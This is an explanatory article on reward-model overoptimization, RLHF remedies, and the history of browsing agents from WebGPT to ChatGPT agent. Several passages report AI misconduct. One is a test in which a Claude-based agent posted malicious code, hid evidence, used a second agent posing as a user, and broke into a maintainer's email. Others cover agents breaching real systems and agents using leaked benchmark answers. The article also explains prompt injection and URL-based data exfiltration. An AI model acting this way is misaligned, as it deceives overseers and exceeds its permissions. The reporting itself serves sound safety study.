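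The best place to stop is where the slope of the gain is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = a/(2b), and the gain reaches zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain reaches zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Relative to the distance already covered at the peak, the gain therefore declines more slowly for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n.

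Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10, and it remained accurate. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so policies could be optimized further against them. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

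### Why equal KL does not mean equal harm

WebGPT's best-of-64 sampling moved at most about 3.2 nats from the cloned model, while the largest model's reinforcement learning run stopped at about 12. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. In terms of d, these distances are 1.8 and 3.5. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is not a fair measure for comparing the two methods, so these distances don't show that reinforcement learning put almost twice as much pressure on the reward model.

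The table uses their formulas with invented constants: a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.7 and b = 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 12 | 1.06 | 1.35 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.49 |

At 12 nats, best-of-n is well past its peak, while reinforcement learning is still improving. In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it.

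This is because the two methods add KL divergence in different ways. Best-of-n only picks the highest-scoring answer from those the starting model writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy repeatedly, and some of the changes add KL divergence without affecting the reward. WebGPT's 12 nats covered every command and answer in a session, so a new way of phrasing searches would count even if it led to the same pages. Conversely, a small but well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior a lot while adding little KL divergence.

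The proxy's own score is a better basis for comparison. By that measure, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Nakano and colleagues had to find by experiment when to stop training WebGPT. They had people evaluate a couple of different KL limits for the largest model, then used the results to choose limits of 10.5 and 6.8 nats for the smaller models. Labelers preferred the largest model's answers after reinforcement learning to the cloned model's, so training had not yet cancelled out its gains, but this doesn't show whether it had already passed the point where people liked the answers most.

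### Remedies and how well they worked

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect. It let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

More comparisons help too. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons brought no improvement, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits useful optimization. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

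√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt and K is the KL divergence. Optimizing beyond K ≈ log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. A thousand relevant comparisons support about 6.9 nats and a million support 13.8. This thousandfold increase in data raises the possible gain by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4.

They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The theory matched the peak scores closely, although a plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They have not yet tested it with human judgments or by training a policy.

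It also matters when developers collect the comparisons. If they pause training to gather new comparisons and train a new reward model, the next stage starts with a proxy suited to the current policy. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting a total distance d into k equal stages adds b · d · log k to the gold score. With the constants from the table, one stage of d = 5 gains 1.5, while two stages of 2.5 gain about 2.4 in total. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test. Anthropic's weekly updates are better evidence, since people preferred the policy trained on newer models' replies even when the total number of comparisons was the same.

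Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for instance by using the lowest. If two models give an answer 2 points and a third gives it −1, the answer gets −1, so the policy gains little from producing answers that only some of the models overrate. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this kind of approach helps, though Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. If all the models learn from people who like long or flattering answers, they can share a bias that combining them won't remove.

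Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that policies trained directly on comparisons, as in DPO, followed the same curve as reinforcement learning when GPT-4 judged them. Correcting for length during training changed how well the policies did at a given KL divergence, but it didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Small models, and models kept close to their starting point, relied on length the most.

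In all these experiments, the original judgments count as correct and only the reward model can be wrong. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their gold model leaves out a second source of error, the gap between what people choose and what they want. That gap may explain much of the GPT-4o problem. If users give more thumbs-ups to flattery, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still reward flattery.

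OpenAI's remedies mostly aimed to catch such problems before a release. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. Both posts appeared within days of the withdrawal, too soon to report whether these measures worked.

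OpenAI said it was also revising how the reward used feedback, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should penalize advice that people later regret, but some people may stay satisfied for a long time with an assistant that always agrees with them.

### Models that game their graders

Training made agreeable responses from GPT-4o more likely because people rated them highly, so its flattery does not require any plan to deceive. Gao and colleagues distinguished this kind of error from one in which a model actively manipulates the measure used to train it. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do that, but expected that later ones might, and warned that their formulas might then fail.

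Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, now thinks models are learning to game their grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, regard RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from wanting to help.

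Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to complete its task. According to Field, it then hid the evidence from the project's maintainer, had a second agent pose as a user to argue that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. The incident shows that a model can try to influence the person checking its work instead of doing acceptable work, though it does not by itself show that training on human ratings caused this behavior.

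In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, unless development slows down. He expects better graders, and fixes for the ways models exploit them, to help for the next few generations of models. But he doubts these will be enough for superintelligence, and thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping it under control. He hopes AI systems will help find a solution.

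GPT-4o's flattery was comparatively easy to correct. Users could see it, and OpenAI reversed it by restoring an older model. It would be much harder for users to catch a model that hid its mistakes from the people rating it.

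## From ChatGPT plugins to deep research: how browsing returned

Links to sources can help users catch a chatbot's mistakes, but ChatGPT launched without a browser and so had no sources to link to. OpenAI brought browsing back in stages, starting in March 2023. By July 2025, ChatGPT could also fill in forms and buy things.

### The browsing plugin

OpenAI announced the first tools for ChatGPT in *ChatGPT plugins* (March 23, 2023) and opened them to a small group of users. Companies such as Expedia and Instacart had built plugins for their own services. OpenAI itself supplied a web browser and a code interpreter that ran programs without internet access.

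OpenAI said earlier work had motivated the browser, naming WebGPT first, then GopherCite, LaMDA and BlenderBot 2, a Facebook chatbot. The list of contributors includes Schulman, Hilton and Christina Kim from WebGPT and Menick from GopherCite.

The plugin also resembled WebGPT in that it read pages as text, searched with Bing and cited its sources. It could send only GET requests, which a browser uses to fetch a page, so it could not submit a form. OpenAI wrote that this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. Its testers had found ways to make plugins without safeguards send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions.

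### Function calling

Plugins worked only inside ChatGPT. In June 2023, OpenAI gave developers a similar ability for their own software, described in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). A developer tells the model which functions exist and what information each one needs. If a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model first writes the name of a weather function with "Boston" as the location. The developer's software runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to answer. The programmer Willison described this as effectively an implementation of ReAct.

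ReAct relied on a few examples in a prompt, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned its models to recognize when a request needs a function and to write the call in a fixed format that software can read. These calls can connect a model to a search engine, a database or an email account.

### ChatGPT search

OpenAI released a new search feature on October 31, 2024. ChatGPT searches automatically based on the question, or when the user requests it, and its replies link to their sources. By February 2025 the feature was open to everyone in the countries where ChatGPT was available, even without an account.

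According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), the new model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples written by models (synthetic data). Some came from o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. By 2024, a stronger model could supply some of the training examples that, for WebGPT, had to come from human demonstrations.

### Deep research

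On February 2, 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, which spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a long report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, a later reasoning model. The team first made a demonstration by prompting existing models, then built browsing tasks and tools for training, according to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*. Fulford, one of the two research leads, had also contributed to ChatGPT plugins.

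Reinforcement learning had added little to the best version of WebGPT, but it was central to deep research. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI said it had trained the model "end-to-end" on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, using the methods behind o1. The model learned to plan a search, carry it out over many steps, and backtrack when a line of inquiry failed.

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), some of the model's training tasks had known answers, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. In both cases, a reasoning model graded the response against the answer or the rubric. The card does not specify the number of tasks, the share of each kind or who wrote the rubrics.

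Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for o1. Deep research had a browser, a programming tool and a newer model, so the gap does not measure the effect of browsing alone. In OpenAI's own tests, it completed more tasks when it could make more tool calls. WebGPT also improved with more computation, but it used that computation to make 64 separate attempts and keep the best result. Deep research can use the extra steps to build on what it has already found.

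### Search-R1, step by step

OpenAI has not published deep research's training procedure in enough detail for others to reproduce it. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) described a much smaller open system that also learns to search by reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

Suppose the question is where the director of *Jaws* was born. One attempt could go as follows:

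1. The model writes that it needs to identify the director first, then writes a search query between two markers.
2. The software detects the markers, runs the search and adds the three best-matching passages to the text. One of them names Steven Spielberg.
3. The model continues from this longer text. It notes that it now needs Spielberg's birthplace and writes a second query.
4. The software adds three more passages, one of which mentions Cincinnati.
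5. The model writes "Cincinnati" between the markers for a final answer, which ends the attempt.
6. The software compares this with the answer in the dataset. If they match exactly, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

Reinforcement learning then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely, but the model did not write all of those tokens. An attempt might contain 120 tokens from the model and 900 from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Training on all of them would push the model toward writing such passages itself, which it is not meant to do.

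Jin and colleagues therefore left the retrieved text out of the loss. Let I_t be 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for a token from a passage. With PPO, training maximizes

(1 / Σ I_t) · Σ I_t · min( q_t · A_t, clip(q_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

This is PPO's usual clipped objective, where q_t is the probability ratio and A_t is the advantage, averaged over only the tokens the model wrote. The passages still influence what the model writes next because they remain in its context. WebGPT did not have this problem in the same form because it received a new summary at each step and wrote only a command in response.

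The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One search before answering, without further training | 30.4% |
| Search-R1, with retrieved text in the loss | 34.3% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

This comes close to the four-way comparison missing from WebGPT's experiments. Search alone added 12.3 points, reinforcement learning alone added 9.5, and the two together added 25.0, slightly more than the sum. When Jin and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the combined gain was 20.4 points, slightly less than the sum. The gains from search and reinforcement learning therefore seem roughly additive. The comparison is imperfect because Search-R1 could search several times, and its reward came from known answers instead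 of human preferences.

The model needed no demonstrations of searching. Unlike GPT-3, Qwen could follow a written description of the format well enough to begin, and if it made a mistake, the software added a line telling it to think again. It learned to search more often during training. The base version learned more slowly than the instruction-tuned one but reached a similar training reward. *ReSearch* (2025) describes another system that learned to combine reasoning and search this way, without examples of the reasoning steps.

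### Known answers and long reports

WebGPT's reward model required human comparisons that were slow to collect, and a model trained against it could learn to exploit its errors. Checking an answer against a known one takes almost no effort, and a confident tone or an impressive-looking source can't raise the score. Jin and colleagues avoided a learned reward model partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

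Exact matching produces its own errors. If the dataset accepts only "Cincinnati", the answer "Cincinnati, Ohio" gets no reward. Unlike WebGPT's labelers, who looked at the evidence, exact matching ignores whether the passages support the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-researched answer.

The larger limitation is that many useful questions have no single answer to match. For example, OpenAI suggested using deep research to write a report on the best commuter bike for a particular person. A grader could use a rubric to check that the report covers price, weight and repairs. It is harder to say in advance how much a missing repair cost should matter compared with a poor recommendation, or whether the report overlooked a better bike. *DRACO* (2026), a test of research agents, says that a fixed procedure can check closed questions but that most real research tasks need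 judgment. All the tests of open-ended research that it compares use a language model as the judge.

Such judges also need checking. *LifeSearch* (2026) had 12 agents write reports on 203 everyday and professional tasks, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade them against rubrics, and compared the scores with people's rankings of the reports. If a developer trains an agent on a judge's scores, the judge in effect becomes a reward model, and the agent can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A detailed rubric makes this harder than a general question about which report is better.

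Long reports are also still incomplete. *DRBench Pro* (2026) measures how much of the expected content a professional report covers. On a sample of 24 tasks, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 52%, with 58% for depth and 48% for breadth. An open-source research program running on DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher. The same model scored about 12 points lower in the researchers' own, simpler software than in that program, so these scores depend heavily on how the software organizes the search.

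### BrowseComp

OpenAI published BrowseComp in 2025 to measure how well agents find information on the web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. This makes it a good test of persistence in searching, but it doesn't test whether a model can weigh conflicting evidence or write a balanced report.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports a score of 68.9% for ChatGPT agent, the successor to deep research, which scored 51.5%. Anthropic reported 83.7% for a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. As of October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led Steel's leaderboard with 92.2%, a result from July.

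GPT-6 Astra was second on that leaderboard, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the state of the art in browsing. The two may both be right, because Astra's score is for a single agent. The table it comes from lists Sol at only 90.4%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%, so Sol's higher score on the leaderboard probably comes from a different setup.

A score also depends on the search engine and the number of searches allowed. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, tested four models with four search providers and limits of 1, 5 or 25 turns. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and 25 turns, reached 89.0%. The margin of error was two to three points, so a difference of a point or two between models at this level is not strong evidence that one is better.

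### When the answers are online

A model with a browser may find the test online, so WebGPT's developers had blocked it from Reddit. When OpenAI tested deep research, it blocked several sites because the answers to one benchmark had leaked widely. When ChatGPT agent attempted Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI also had a second model read everything the tools returned. If a page seemed to exist mainly to give the answer to that question, OpenAI counted the attempt as wrong.

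In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on six medical benchmarks. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba whose searches outsiders can inspect. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of them. In one example, it dropped its own reasoning as soon as it found the answer on a homework site. When an answer had leaked, the agent's accuracy was above 95%, however hard the questions were.

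The effect on overall scores was smaller, at most 4%. On a medical subset of Humanity's Last Exam, web search raised Tongyi's score from 15% to 25%, so leaked answers explain only part of the benefit. The pattern was similar on BrowseComp, where Anthropic later found 11 more problems that a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved 8 of them.

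### How well citations support an answer

Nakano and colleagues hoped references would let labelers and users check an answer, though they called references "far from a panacea". OpenAI made a similar argument for plugins and later promoted deep research's reports as well documented and verified. Further down in the launch post, OpenAI warned that deep research could make up facts, treat rumors as authoritative and fail to convey uncertainty, though it said the system hallucinated less than the existing ChatGPT models.

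Browsing helps with short factual questions. On SimpleQA, o4-mini had answered 24% of questions correctly without a browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 95.4% for o3 with browsing. These are different models, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation. ChatGPT agent scored slightly lower, at 91.4%, but OpenAI found that some of its apparent errors came from flaws in the answer key, which the agent's more thorough research had exposed.

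An answer can be correct even if the sources it cites don't support it. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sources that models cited supported their answers to medical questions. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support from the cited sources, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar tested a different skill, tracing a text to its source. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the originals. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong.

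Chen and colleagues had found that WebGPT's passages fully supported 95% of its sentences. The figures are not directly comparable because the questions and standards differed, but quoting exact passages probably helped WebGPT. When a citation links to a whole web page, the reader has to find the relevant passage. Deep research can cite specific sentences, which makes checking easier.

Both audits tested systems from before the latest models, and accuracy has since improved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that, with web search on, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. This relative figure doesn't show how many responses still had errors or whether the cited pages support the text. The hope behind WebGPT has held up in the limited sense that references let people check an answer, though they still have to do the checking themselves.

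### From reading the web to acting on it

ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, 2025, combined deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that clicked and typed on websites. It had a text browser, a visual browser that worked with pages as people see them, and a terminal for running code. Users could connect their email or log in to a website and let the agent continue. OpenAI described it as the first release in which users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web.

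| System | What it could do on the web | A main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | Search and follow links | No command for filling in forms |
| Browsing plugin (2023) | Search and fetch pages | GET requests only |
| Deep research (2025) | Search, click, scroll and read files | Could not open web addresses it had made up |
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | Also fill in forms and use accounts the user had logged in to | Had to ask before actions with real consequences |

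Fulford's team had started with research partly because an agent that only reads raises fewer safety concerns than one that acts. But reading also has risks, because a web page can contain instructions meant for the model. This is called prompt injection. For example, a shopping page might contain hidden instructions to recommend a certain product or to send the user's private data to a stranger. The model receives the page and the user's request as text in the same context, so it may follow the page's instructions instead of the user's.

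OpenAI had already warned about this when it introduced function calling. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask users to confirm before the model sends an email or makes a purchase. Developers can't follow the first part of this advice when a model browses the web, since anyone can publish a page.

OpenAI did not let deep research construct arbitrary web addresses, because a browser that is limited to reading pages can still leak data. If an attacker gets a model to open an address with the user's password at the end, the attacker's server receives the password as soon as the model requests the page, even though the model has not submitted a form or changed anything.

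OpenAI also trained its models to ignore planted instructions. Before this training, between 1.5% and 4% of text attacks on deep research succeeded, depending on the type. Afterward, at most 0.5% did. In tests that included images, the success rate fell from as high as 18.5% to at most 2.6%. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its tests.

ChatGPT agent's results were more mixed. It ignored 99.5% of the planted instructions in a test with its text browser and 95% in one with its visual browser. But it resisted only 67% of attacks meant to make it fetch and reveal private information, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. These figures are for the model alone. OpenAI also added monitoring software, turned off ChatGPT's memory, and paused the agent if a user stopped watching while it worked somewhere sensitive, such as an email account. The agent asked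 for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in every test involving a financial transaction.

In February 2026, OpenAI let users connect deep research to any app, including private data sources. The same update let them restrict searches to sites they trust, which reduces exposure to planted instructions but limits what the model can find.

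### The burden of proof

Nakano and colleagues called for stronger proof of safety before more capable models got access to the web, "even at train time". They suggested tripwire tests, which would give a model a chance to misbehave so that researchers could catch it early. WebGPT posed little risk because it had few commands and limited abilities, but neither limit applies to current agents.

Incidents in 2026 showed that the risk begins before a product's release. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what happened, but judged that the models had acted recklessly and given too little weight to signs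 that the systems were real. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal in June. The government did not learn of it until September.

AI developers now publish far more safety testing than WebGPT's team did, including success rates for specific attacks. But resisting two thirds of attempts to steal private data does not by itself meet a high burden of proof, so the safety of such a model depends on the restrictions around it. The incidents at Anthropic show that one mistake in setting up those restrictions can give a capable model access nobody intended.
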